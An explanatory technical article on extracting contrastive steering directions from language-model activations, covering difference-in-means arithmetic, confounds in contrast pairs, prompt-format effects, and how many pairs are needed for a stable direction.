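# How reliable are behavioural directions extracted from small contrastive datasets?

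## What a contrastive direction is and what can be wrong with it

A contrastive direction is a list of numbers that researchers compute from a language model's internal state and take to represent one property of a text, such as whether a claim comes from a credible source or whether an answer flatters the user. To compute it, they write pairs of texts that should differ only in that property, run both texts in each pair through the model, and average the differences in its internal state. They then use the direction to detect the property in new texts or to change how the model behaves. The method is simple and takes little compute, but it produces a direction even from badly chosen pairs, because any set of pairs has an average difference. The main difficulty is finding out whether that average represents the property researchers name it after.

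### From two sentences to a direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. The model's layers run in sequence, and each layer computes an update from a token's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds it to that token's vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, it has 1,600 numbers. At the last token of a sentence, it can carry information about all the preceding text, so researchers often record it there.

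Take two sentences that Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, use to vary the authority behind a claim: "The grass is definitely purple" and "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." They form a contrast pair, with the credible version as the positive side. A researcher runs each sentence through the model, records the residual stream at one layer and one token position (the word "purple", for instance, which closes both), and subtracts the unreliable side from the credible side. That gives the pair's difference vector. A similar pair about an orange sky gives a second one. With made-up activations of three numbers each:

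| Pair | Credible side | Unreliable side | Difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | (7, 4, 3) | (2, 1, 1) | (5, 3, 2) |
| Sky | (6, 5, −1) | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 3, −2) |
| Average | (6.5, 4.5, 1) | (2.5, 1.5, 1) | (4, 3, 0) |

The average in the bottom right corner is the difference in means. For n pairs with activations aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻, it is m = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻). Its length here is √(16 + 9) = 5, and dividing m by 5 gives the direction, (0.8, 0.6, 0).

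*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) defines the method as subtracting the mean of any set of texts without the property from the mean of any set with it, so pairs are not strictly necessary. But pairs have a large advantage because whatever both sides share, such as the topic of grass, cancels out in the subtraction. They also let a researcher inspect individual difference vectors before averaging them.

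Researchers compare two vectors using cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For the grass and sky difference vectors, the products add up to 15 + 9 − 4 = 20 and the lengths are about 6.16 and 4.69, so the cosine is 0.69. Two random vectors in three dimensions can easily have a cosine this high, but two random vectors of 1,600 numbers almost always have a cosine within 0.1 of zero. In a real model, 0.69 would therefore be strong evidence that the two pairs have something in common, but it wouldn't show what that is.

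A direction can also be the axis along which the difference vectors vary most (their first principal component), or the weights of a classifier trained to separate the two sides of the pairs. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared both with the difference in means on seven behaviours in a seven-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The difference in means changed the model's answers most effectively on all seven. On corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the average probability of the target answer was 86 per cent with the difference in means, 79 with the classifier and 64 with the principal component.

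Im and Li also prove that, of all fixed vectors one could add to the negative activations, the difference in means brings them closest to their positive partners in mean squared error. This is because, for any vector v, the average of ‖dᵢ − v‖² over the difference vectors dᵢ equals the average of ‖dᵢ − m‖² plus ‖m − v‖², where m is the difference in means, and the second term is zero only when v = m. But the result holds for any set of pairs, including badly matched ones.

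### Reading, steering and the origin of the method

Reading means using a direction to detect the property in a new text. The researcher multiplies each number in the text's activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the products. With the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), the two credible sentences in the table score 8.0 and 7.8 and the two unreliable ones score 2.2 and 3.6, so a cut-off at 5 separates them.

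Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations as it runs, to change its output. Adding five times the direction to the grass rumour moves its activation from (2, 1, 1) to (6, 4, 1), close to the credible version's (7, 4, 3). In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result while a model continued the phrase "I hate you because". The continuation became "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

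Turner and colleagues called their technique activation addition. It was related to earlier arithmetic on word vectors and to steering vectors found by numerical optimisation, but it needed only a single pair and no training. Later in 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues, in *Representation Engineering*, grouped reading and control under that name and applied both to honesty, power-seeking and other safety-relevant properties. That December, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with an average over hundreds, the form that most later work tests. (Later papers usually cite it under Rimsky, the first author's name in the 2024 conference version.) *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that vectors from 250 training samples moved 29 to 43 per cent of test inputs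 the wrong way, depending on prompt format.

Researchers still work with a few dozen pairs partly because someone has to write them. Panickssery and colleagues had between 290 and 1,000 pairs per behaviour, but they drew mainly on an existing collection of multiple-choice questions, and a researcher studying a new property often has no such collection. Early results also made small datasets look sufficient. Zou and colleagues call 5 to 128 texts typically effective. They extracted truthfulness directions from three different sources, the smallest with about ten examples, and tested them on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Average accuracy over three Llama 2 chat models was 57, 61 and 61 per cent for the three sources, which they took as a sign that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth. The models may have one, but similar accuracy does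 not establish that the directions agree, since two rather different vectors can sort the same questions about equally well.

All of this requires access to a model's activations, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It comes mostly from models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, though Zou and colleagues studied models with up to 70 billion. Whether the findings carry over to the largest commercial systems is an open question.

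### What a difference vector contains

If the two sides of a pair differ only in the intended property, subtraction isolates that property. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) points out that in practice the sides often also differ in length, syntax, wording and format. In the grass pair, for example, the credible side has five words and the unreliable side has ten. One sentence states the claim directly, while the other puts it in a subordinate clause. The word "definitely" also expresses confidence, which is not quite the same as having a good source.

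It helps to write the difference vector of pair i as a sum:

dᵢ = p + c + eᵢ

Here p is the contribution of the intended property, and c is the contribution of confounds, which are other properties that differ systematically between the two sides, such as length if the rumour is consistently the longer text. The term eᵢ is noise particular to the pair, such as a quirk of grass or of the colour purple that interacts with the wording. The noise averages to zero by definition over all the pairs one could have written in the same way, because any nonzero average would be part of p or c.

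Suppose that in the made-up example the first number tracks credibility and the second tracks brevity. Then p = (4, 0, 0) and c = (0, 3, 0), and the noise is (1, 0, 2) for the grass pair and (−1, 0, −2) for the sky pair. These two noise vectors cancel. Real noise almost never cancels completely, but its average tends to shrink as pairs are added, while p and c do not change. With unlimited pairs of the same kind, the estimate would converge to p + c scaled to length one. We call this the limit direction. Here it is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and its cosine with p is 0.8. Adding more pairs with the same fault will not raise that cosine.

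The direction gives misleading scores when brevity and credibility no longer go together. A five-word rumour with the activation (2, 4, 1) would score 4.0 on this direction, whereas the ten-word rumour scored 2.2, even though the shorter rumour is no more credible.

The difference vectors contain p and c only as a sum, so somebody has to know, or find out by other means, that the second number has to do with length. For this reason, the two advantages that Panickssery and colleagues claim for their method are not equally strong. They write that hundreds of diverse pairs reduce noise, and that varying only the answer while keeping the rest of the prompt constant cancels out confounding variables. The first claim follows from the arithmetic, at least for the noise term. The second depends on what else changes with the answer. In their format, both sides present the same multiple-choice question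 and end in different answer letters, "A" or "B", and they observe that the activations can always be told apart by letter. If the target answer were always "A", the letter difference would be part of c.

Randomising the letters is a good precaution because it turns this confound into noise, which averaging can reduce. But Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised them in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* and still found that, in many datasets, steering worked better when the target answer carried one letter than when it carried the other.

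The sum is itself a simplification because it assumes that the intended property adds roughly the same vector in every pair, and a model may have no such vector. Tan and colleagues suggest that when a behaviour hardly responded to steering, the model may not represent it linearly, or may represent as several behaviours what a person sees as one. If the second explanation applied to credibility, the model's representations of a medical journal and an eyewitness would have rather little in common. p would then be only an average over the kinds of source in the dataset, and a different mix would give a different p.

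### Three questions about a direction

Checks on a direction can address three questions:

1. Would other pairs of the same kind give the same direction? This depends on how much of the noise eᵢ is left after averaging.
2. Is it the direction of the intended property? This depends on how large c is beside p.
3. Does the model use it? The sum p + c + eᵢ does not settle this at all, because the answer lies in what the later layers do with the vector.

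A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to another. If the rumour is the longer text in all of a thousand credibility pairs, another thousand pairs like them will give almost the same direction, and both directions will partly represent length. With ten perfectly matched pairs on ten unrelated topics, c is close to zero, but the estimate may still point well away from p because ten pairs leave too much noise.

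Zou and colleagues warn that reading techniques alone provide evidence only of a correlation between activations and a concept, and that what works for reading may not work for control. Shih and colleagues report a direction that separated high from low authority almost perfectly, but intervening along it at any single layer hardly changed which answer the model chose.

Successful steering does not show that a direction is labelled correctly. Adding p + c to the activations adds both components, so if the model then accepts more claims, c may be the cause. A researcher could believe that she had made a source look more credible when she had made the sentence sound more blunt. Successful steering also does not show that the model relies on the direction without intervention, since steering can have effects that ordinary variation along that direction never has.

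Still, the answers are related in practice. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the cosine similarity between each of 250 difference vectors per dataset and their average. In datasets where these cosines are high, steering has larger effects and moves fewer inputs the wrong way. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that similar measures track how close the recovered vector is to the true one in synthetic data, where the true vector is known. With real pairs, the true vector is unknown, and a confound present in every pair will also make the difference vectors point in similar directions.

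## Writing the pairs

The pairs determine what a direction can represent. An early hint of how much depends on them came from contrast-consistent search, a method Collin Burns and colleagues presented in 2023 for finding a direction for truth. The method makes two copies of each text and appends "label: positive" to one and "label: negative" to the other. Without being given the correct labels, it then searches for a direction along which the two copies receive confident and opposite scores, as a statement and its negation should.

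When Burns and colleagues kept the pairs but replaced this search with simpler procedures, accuracy hardly fell. It was 71.2 per cent with the search, 69.8 with a form of linear discriminant analysis (a standard classification technique) and 69.2 with the first principal component of the difference vectors. Even so, discussions of the method often credited the search for its success.

This is probably because a direction along which the difference between the two copies' scores has high variance already tends to give confident and opposite scores. Before searching, the method subtracts each side's average activation, which removes the average effect of the label's wording. If x and y are the scores of the two copies along some direction, both now average zero, and the variance of x − y is E[x²] + E[y²] − 2E[xy], where E is the average over pairs. The first two terms are large when scores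 are far from zero, and the last term adds to the total when x and y have opposite signs.

This comparison shows only that, with these pairs fixed, the procedure mattered little for reading. For steering, Im and Li found larger gaps between procedures. Measuring how much the pairs matter requires varying them.

### What goes into each side

A pair can be two different prompts or one prompt with two answers. The choice depends mostly on whether the property belongs to what the model reads or to what it does. For example, credibility belongs to the text the model reads, so the prompts have to differ, while corrigibility belongs to the model's answer, so one question can have both a corrigible and an incorrigible answer. Wang and colleagues observe that behaviours suit this second form, whereas a word such as "bank" has no equally natural pair of responses. Sharing the question removes many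 accidental differences, but it also puts the whole contrast in the answer, which is often a single letter.

For behaviours, a researcher can build the contrast from three ingredients, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* gives a reason for each:

- An appended answer should activate whatever the model represents when it produces that answer.
- An instruction placed before the question, such as to respond as someone who accepts changes to their goals, draws on the model's training to follow instructions.
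- Worked examples, here five questions with answers of the desired kind, draw on its ability to continue a pattern.

Each ingredient can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. With none of them, the two sides would be identical and the difference vector would be zero, so seven formats remain.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares all seven formats on 36 multiple-choice datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. For each dataset and format, the experimenters averaged 250 difference vectors at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, then used the average to steer the model on 500 other questions, which were always in the same plain format. The effect size was the change in the gap between the target answer's logit and the other answer's logit. Logits are the scores the model assigns before it converts them into probabilities.

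Averaged over the datasets, every format had a positive effect and none clearly outperformed the rest. The choice of behaviour mattered much more. The anti-steerable share, the fraction of test inputs that steering moves in the opposite of the intended direction, ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours, compared with 29 to 43 per cent across formats. On the six behaviours that responded worst, about half the inputs moved the wrong way, and for some formats the average effect was negative. Changing the format alone is therefore unlikely to help much when a behaviour steers badly.

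The directions themselves differed a great deal, even though they came from the same questions:

| Formats compared | Cosine similarity of their directions |
|---|---|
| Any two of the seven | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| Two with an appended answer | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Two with an appended answer plus an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| Two without an appended answer | 0.32 to 0.44 |

Sampling noise can't explain these gaps, because repeated samples of 200 to 500 pairs in one format gave directions with cosines above 0.99. With more pairs, each format converges to a different direction, probably in part because the model is computing something different when the researcher reads its activations. The model is about to choose a letter if the prompt has no appended answer, but if there is one, it has already read the letter and is predicting what follows, most likely a closing bracket.

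### How several directions can serve one behaviour

Vectors at nearly right angles can steer about equally well if they share the component that affects the model's answer. Suppose the intended property contributes p = (3, 0, 0), one format adds a confound (0, 4, 0), and another adds (0, 0, 4). The two differences in means are (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4), and their cosine is 9/25, or 0.36. If the model's answer depends only on the first number, both vectors change it by the same amount. Both are mediocre estimates of p, since each has a cosine of 0.6 with it, but a steering test on that answer would not show this or which format was better.

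The intended property could also differ between formats, since an instruction to be corrigible and a corrigible answer may activate separate representations that later lead to the same letter. The results fit either account. The comparison also added each vector at its original length, so a longer vector could have made up for a worse direction.

Either way, it is misleading to speak of "the" corrigibility direction without naming the format that produced it. The differences matter more for reading than for this kind of steering, because a new text can score high through the second or third number alone. A sensible default is to write pairs in the format where the direction will be used.

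A researcher can also average the vectors from different formats. In the example, the average of the two vectors is (3, 2, 2), whose cosine with p is 0.73 rather than 0.6. With four formats whose confounds are equally large and at right angles to one another, the cosine would be 0.83. Averaging helps only to the extent that the confounds differ, and it would not reduce a confound that all four formats share.

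### Templates and topics

The same reasoning applies to templates, which are fixed wordings with slots, such as "According to [source], [claim]". A single template makes pairs easy to write and check. Its words are the same on both sides of a pair, so much of their effect cancels, but some can remain because the words interact with what fills the slots. For example, "According to" may suggest more doubt before a rumour than before a journal, and with only one template that interaction is part of every difference vector. With several templates, some of the interaction varies between pairs, so averaging reduces it.

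A single template can produce usable directions. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 67 behaviours in three open-weight models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, using about 50 pairs per behaviour. For each pair, they put one prompt through a shared template twice, once with the behaviour expressed and once with it suppressed, and read the model's activations at the final prompt token. They accepted a direction only if steering along it changed a judge model's score for that behaviour as intended. 52 behaviours passed on two of the models, and 47 passed on the third. Because they used only one template, it is unclear whether different wording would have worked for the 15 to 20 behaviours that failed on each model.

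For topics, the case for variety is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the noise in each difference vector has a part that all pairs on the same topic share, with variance s², and a part that comes from the individual wording, with variance w². With T topics and k pairs on each, the variance left in the average is

s²/T + w²/(Tk)

If the variance between topics and the variance between pairs on the same topic are both 1, the average of 48 pairs has a variance of 0.042 when each pair is on a different topic. With six topics and eight pairs on each, the variance is 0.188, more than four times as much, because eight pairs about grass all share whatever is peculiar to grass. Under these assumptions, spreading a fixed number of pairs over more topics never increases the variance.

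The one good reason to write a second pair on some topics is to check whether an odd-looking difference vector comes from the topic or the wording, which a single pair can't show. Using 24 topics with two pairs on each gives 0.063, which is modestly worse but makes this check possible.

### Letting a model write the pairs

People write pairs slowly, and one person's habits can affect a whole dataset. A language model can produce hundreds of pairs in minutes, but its stylistic habits may correlate with the property being studied, for instance if it writes every unreliable source in a chattier style. Translation also matters, since native and translated texts can give different directions. AutoLexSteer, the pipeline by Wang and colleagues, shows how much checking machine-written pairs may need.

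The pipeline builds vectors that push a model from one word towards a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". The format of its pairs comes from a guessing game. The model has to guess a word from clues such as "money, finance, teller, account" on the positive side and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" on the negative side. The shared clues keep both sides in the same area of meaning, and the other clues create the contrast.

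For each of 15 target nouns, the pipeline takes candidate words from WordNet, a database of word meanings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rates whether each candidate is related to the target, distinct from it and easy to confuse with it. GPT-4o then writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each chosen word pair, with two or three shared clues and four or five clues particular to each word. Four filters follow:

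1. A lexical filter drops a pair if any clue is one of the two words, a variant of either, a near-synonym or one of 28 vague words such as "thing". It also drops a pair if the two lists differ in length by more than two tokens.
2. GPT-4o answers six yes-or-no questions about each remaining pair, including whether the clues fit the right word and whether the lists match in style. The pair survives only if all the answers are favourable in three separate runs.
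3. A classifier tries to tell positive from negative lists by the steered model's own activations. The filter rejects material on which the classifier would rank a random positive list above a random negative one less than 70 per cent of the time.
4. A last filter merges pairs whose positive lists overlap by more than 85 per cent, so that near-copies don't pass for independent evidence.

About 130 of the 500 pairs survive filtering. The first filter removes roughly 18 per cent, mostly for leaked answers and vague clues. The instructions to GPT-4o forbid using either word or a simple variant, but the pairs evidently still need checking.

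Wang and colleagues then removed one filter at a time and steered Llama-3.1-8B with the resulting vectors. GPT-4o scored the continuations from 0 to 2 for how clearly they shifted to the target word. These are the scores on sentences that already suggest the target:

| Filters used | Score |
|---|---|
| All four | 1.28 |
| Without the lexical filter | 1.18 |
| Without GPT-4o's check | 1.11 |
| Without the classifier | 0.84 |
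| Without merging near-copies | 1.26 |

Removing the classifier also made the vector less selective. On sentences unrelated to either word, its score rose from 0.18 to 0.32. Removing a filter should leave more pairs, so a shortage of data is an unlikely explanation.

The classifier contributes a lot, but it selects pairs that the model's activations can separate, regardless of what separates them. If all the credible texts in a dataset were shorter than the unreliable ones, the pairs would pass on length alone. The classifier is useful here partly because the first two filters have already removed many such differences. Once a researcher has selected pairs for separability, good separation on those same pairs is no longer much evidence for the direction.

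The project also offers some evidence on breadth. A vector built from the contrast with "treasury" alone worked on sentences where the model would otherwise have written "treasury", but where it would have written "lender", the vector tended to produce another neighbouring word instead of the target. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors from five source words per target. For the three targets they illustrate, the cosines between those vectors were only about 0.3 to 0.4. The averaged vector scored 1.46 on sentences suggesting the target, up from 1.28. It scored 0.59 on sentences suggesting related words not used to build it, against 0.23 on unrelated ones. But it also drew on about five times as many pairs, so breadth may not fully explain these results.

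In a smaller experiment on refusal, clue lists scored 1.66 on harmful requests and multiple-choice pairs 1.36. The clue lists also produced less refusal of harmless requests, 0.28 against 0.58. This need not contradict the finding that format hardly matters for steering, because the seven formats in that comparison all used the same questions, whereas the clue lists replaced the content. Wang and colleagues call their behavioural results preliminary. GPT-4o also wrote the lists, checked them and judged the outcomes, so the same blind spots could affect all three steps, although its verdicts on success matched the majority of three human raters in 87 per cent of a sample.

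### Screening prompts by what they elicit

Ong and colleagues instead screened the prompts on which they measured steering. They wrote six sets, ranging from ambiguous requests to borderline-harmful ones, with the rule that a prompt should give a behaviour a chance to appear without naming it. For example, a prompt for measuring refusal makes refusing a reasonable option but never asks for it.

A set then had to pass two tests in a trial run. First, steering a behaviour had to change that behaviour's score on the prompts, which excludes prompts on which the behaviour can't appear. Second, this change had to be at least 1.5 times the largest effect on any other behaviour, which excludes prompts on which the scores for all behaviours change together.

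The writing rule also applies to contrast pairs, so a credibility pair should give a reason to trust or doubt a source without stating whether the source is credible. The two tests are harder to apply because they need a working direction, which the pairs are supposed to provide. A researcher could apply them in a second round, but keeping only the text on which a direction works will make that direction look stronger than it would on unselected text.

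### Where to read the activation

In these models, a token's activation depends on that token and the ones before it, so researchers have to read the activation after the words that differ. Ideally, the token they read is also the same on both sides. An appended answer letter differs between the sides, which is why researchers randomise the letters. Reading the end of a prompt without an appended answer avoids this problem if both prompts end in the same token. The clue lists in AutoLexSteer can end in different words, such as "account" and "reserve", so it has to rely on averaging over many lists to dilute the effect of any one ending.

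The position where activations are read also affects what the direction represents. Right after the words "botany journal" or "unverified rumor", the difference vector probably contains a lot about journals and rumours themselves. At the end of the claim that follows, it contains what the model has carried forward from the source. That later position is better for studying how the source affects the model's treatment of the claim, even if the difference is smaller there.

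### One credibility pair in five versions

The grass pair from the previous section breaks several of these rules. The table rewrites it in four steps.

| Version | Credible side | Unreliable side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The grass is definitely purple. | There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple. |
| 2 | According to a botany journal, the grass is purple. | According to an unverified rumor, the grass is purple. |
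| 3 | According to a botany journal, the grass on Orrin Island turns purple in autumn. | According to an unverified rumor, the grass on Orrin Island turns purple in autumn. |
| 4 | According to a botany journal, the grass on Orrin Island turns purple in autumn. | According to a gossip magazine, the grass on Orrin Island turns purple in autumn. |
| 5 | According to a botanist who visited Orrin Island, the grass there turns purple in autumn. | According to a botanist who avoided Orrin Island, the grass there turns purple in autumn. |

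In version 2, both sides have a source, whereas the credible side previously had none. Both sides also have the same sentence structure and nine words each. Equal word counts don't guarantee equal token counts, so the token counts are worth checking with the tokenizer. Both sides end in the same words, so activations can be read at a token they share.

However, the model has presumably learned that grass is green, so the credible side of version 2 attributes an obvious falsehood to a good source. The difference vector might then reflect the mismatch between the journal and the claim. Version 3 moves the claim to an invented island, so nothing the model has learned confirms or contradicts it.

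The word "unverified" still states the verdict, and a direction extracted from many such pairs could represent only that word and related words. In version 4 the model has to infer that a gossip magazine is a poor source on grass. But the pair now also differs in subject, because a botany journal is about plants and a gossip magazine is about celebrities.

Version 5 changes a single word and keeps the profession, subject and length the same. Its two sentences still differ in whether the source visited or avoided something, which has a meaning apart from credibility. More rewriting won't remove that difference, but a different pair can counteract it: "According to a critic who avoided the studio's parties, its new film is excellent", with "attended" on the unreliable side. Here avoiding something makes the source more credible, so across the two pairs "avoided" appears on both the reliable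 and unreliable sides.

First-hand knowledge and independence are only two grounds for trusting a source. A fuller dataset would add expertise, track record and editorial checking, each in several templates and with a new claim in nearly every pair. Comparing difference vectors within and between these grounds would give some indication of whether the model treats them as one property. However, swapping "visited" for "avoided" probably changes the activations much less than swapping "definitely" for "unverified rumor", so these more careful contrasts will have more noise relative to the signal, and the researcher will need more pairs to average it out.

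## How many pairs are enough

The number of pairs needed to extract a direction depends mainly on how closely the difference vectors from individual pairs agree. One pair would be enough if they all pointed the same way, and more are needed as they agree less.

### The error of an average

As before, the difference vector of pair i is dᵢ = p + c + eᵢ. Let g = p + c, so the limit direction is g/‖g‖. We assume that the pairs are independent and that their difference vectors have about the same length, which we take as the unit. Let ρ be the mean cosine similarity between difference vectors from different pairs.

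1. For vectors of length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers (the dot product). The dot product of dᵢ and dⱼ contains g·g and three terms involving noise, which average zero. So ρ = ‖g‖², and the noise has an average squared length of 1 − ρ.
2. Averaging n difference vectors leaves g unchanged and divides the squared length of the noise by n. The squared length of the average is therefore about ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.
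3. The averages of two separate samples of n pairs have only g in common, so their dot product is about ρ. Dividing by the product of their lengths gives their cosine, ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which simplifies to

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

4. The dot product of one average with g is also about ρ, but g has no noise of its own. The cosine between the average and the limit direction is therefore the square root of the expression above.

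Psychologists call this expression the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it has more questions. Because of the square root, the directions from two samples are each closer to the limit direction than to each other. If their cosine with each other is 0.90, for example, each has a cosine of about 0.95 with the limit direction.

The table gives the cosine with the limit direction for three values of ρ, and the number of pairs that brings it to 0.95.

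| ρ | 10 pairs | 30 pairs | 100 pairs | 300 pairs | Pairs for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 84 |
| 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 454 |

A few dozen pairs are plenty in the first row and far too few in the last. Even a cosine of 0.95 leaves noise about a third as long as g. The direction doesn't become stable at any particular number of pairs. Once the cosine is close to 1, doubling the pairs roughly halves the remaining distance to 1. For example, at ρ = 0.1, going from 84 pairs to 168 raises the cosine from 0.95 to 0.97.

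All these figures concern the limit direction. In the first section's made-up example, that direction had a cosine of only 0.8 with credibility. An estimate with a cosine of 0.95 with the limit direction would therefore have a cosine of about 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 with credibility.

### When the formula holds

The assumption of similar lengths seems reasonable for at least one common kind of dataset. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun plotted the lengths of 500 difference vectors for each of 36 behaviours. The lengths formed a single, roughly symmetric peak in every dataset, so a few very long vectors probably didn't dominate the averages. Even if the lengths have a standard deviation of 30 per cent of their mean, a researcher needs only about a tenth more pairs when ρ = 0.1, provided the lengths are unrelated to the vectors' directions.

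The derivation also treats the squared length of the leftover noise as equal to its average. This works when the noise spreads over many dimensions, because chance variations in different dimensions largely cancel out. With bell-shaped noise spread evenly over 50 dimensions, the squared length typically varies by about 20 per cent from sample to sample. If all the noise lay along one dimension, it would vary by about 140 per cent. The formula would then describe a typical sample poorly, so two researchers with 30 similar pairs each could get very different results, one an excellent direction and the other a bad one.

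To estimate ρ, a researcher can compute the cosine between each difference vector and every other one, then average the results. Using the cosine between each vector and their overall average inflates the result, because each vector is part of that average. With 30 unrelated vectors, the cosines with the average would still be about 0.18, whereas the cosines between different vectors would average about zero.

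When ρ is close to zero, small differences in its value greatly change the number of pairs needed. A cosine of 0.95 requires 454 pairs if ρ is 0.02 and 917 if it is 0.01. An estimate this low probably means that the pairs have very little in common, so the researcher should look at them again before writing hundreds more.

### Pairs that share a topic

The formula counts independent pairs, but pairs on the same topic share some of their noise. Suppose that the shared part is a fraction q of the noise variance and that there are k pairs on each topic. Then n pairs reduce the noise only as much as this many independent ones:

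n / (1 + (k − 1)q)

In the previous section's example, 48 pairs covered six topics, and pairs on the same topic shared half their noise variance. The 48 pairs count as about 11 pairs on separate topics (48/4.5). If ρ between topics is 0.1, the direction's cosine with the limit is about 0.74, whereas 48 pairs on separate topics would give 0.92.

Repeating topics also makes the direction look more reliable than it is. Pairs on the same topic resemble each other, with a mean cosine of 0.55 under these assumptions, so averaging over all the pairs gives an estimate of about 0.17 for ρ instead of 0.1. A researcher who put 0.17 and 48 into the formula would expect a cosine of 0.95 with the limit, but the actual cosine would be 0.74. Avoiding this mistake requires estimating ρ only from cosines between pairs on different topics and counting the 48 pairs as 11.

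Prompts can overlap in the same way as topics. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, extracted directions for 50 behaviours from Llama 3.1 8B with 200 examples per behaviour. They wrote five prompts that encourage the behaviour and five that discourage it, and combined each prompt with the same 20 questions, so the 100 examples on each side use only five different prompts.

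If each encouraging prompt has one discouraging partner and half the noise comes from the wording of these prompts, the 100 resulting difference vectors count as about ten independent ones. Writing more prompts would raise that count, but adding questions would hardly help, because under this assumption even an unlimited number of questions would not raise it above ten.

### A related result for concept vectors

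Statisticians would expect the variance of an average to be inversely proportional to the number of independent examples. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) shows that the same rate holds for concept activation vectors, an older method related to contrastive directions. To build one, a researcher collects examples of a concept, such as pictures of stripes, and a set of random examples, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets' activations. The classifier's weights form the vector, which varies with the choice of random examples.

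Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept examples fixed and let the number of random examples, N, grow. This matches common practice, since somebody has to label the concept examples (one widely used collection has about 50 per concept), whereas random ones take almost no effort to collect. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector, summed over all its components, falls as 1/N. For the difference in means, this variance is exactly the total variance of the random examples' activations divided by N.

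They tested this with N between 10 and 300, computing 50 vectors at each size and repeating the procedure ten times. The rate held approximately for image, tabular, text and combined image-text models. The largest text-only model had 1.7 billion parameters.

But the vector converges only to the limit for those particular concept examples. If most of the 50 pictures of stripes show zebras, adding more random pictures won't correct for that. In a supplementary experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples instead, and adding more generally made the vector more stable too. They warn that a larger set can still represent the concept badly. Each added contrast pair puts one more example on both sides, so all the noise falls as the number of pairs grows.

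Researchers use the concept vector to compute a score, which is the share of inputs in a class, such as pictures of zebras, for which a small step along the vector would raise the model's confidence in that class. Less expectedly, they found that in many settings the variance of this score fell at first and then levelled off, even though the vector itself kept becoming more stable.

Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to inputs on which the step has almost no effect. The score depends only on whether each effect is positive or negative, so a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign for such an input. If the effect is exactly zero in the limit, its sign stays random however many examples go into the vector. They recommend putting all the random examples into one vector to get a stable vector, and averaging the scores of several smaller runs to get a stable score.

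The anti-steerable share also depends only on the sign of each test input's response to steering. If many inputs hardly respond, the share could differ noticeably between two directions with a cosine of 0.99. With only a few dozen pairs, splitting the data into several runs would make every direction worse. It is more practical to report the average effect beside the share, because the average changes only slightly when the direction does.

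### What experiments found

Braun tested how the number of pairs affects the extracted direction. For each of the 36 behaviours, he computed a reference direction from 500 pairs at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. He then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, in steps of 15, with 25 draws of each size, and measured the cosine between each subset's direction and the reference. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. He concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most of these datasets.

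These cosines somewhat overestimate agreement with the limit direction, because the subsets come from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Even if the difference vectors were pure noise, the direction from a subset of n pairs would have a cosine of about √(n/500) with the direction from all 500. At 150 pairs that is 0.55, whereas directions from separate samples would have an expected cosine of zero.

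The model above can correct for the overlap. With a subset of n pairs inside a reference of 500, the expected cosine is

√[(ρ + (1 − ρ)/500) / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)]

A cosine of 0.95 at n = 150 implies that ρ is about 0.04. The 500-pair reference would then have a cosine of 0.98 with the limit direction, and the 150-pair subset would have a cosine of 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93, with it. Two separate samples of 150 pairs would have a cosine of 0.86 with each other, and reaching 0.95 with the limit direction would take about 225 pairs. Braun's practical advice still largely holds after this correction, but anyone who repeats his experiment with fresh pairs should expect lower cosines than his. The same kind of overlap may have contributed to the cosines above 0.99 in the earlier comparison of prompt formats, if those repeated samples came from a common pool.

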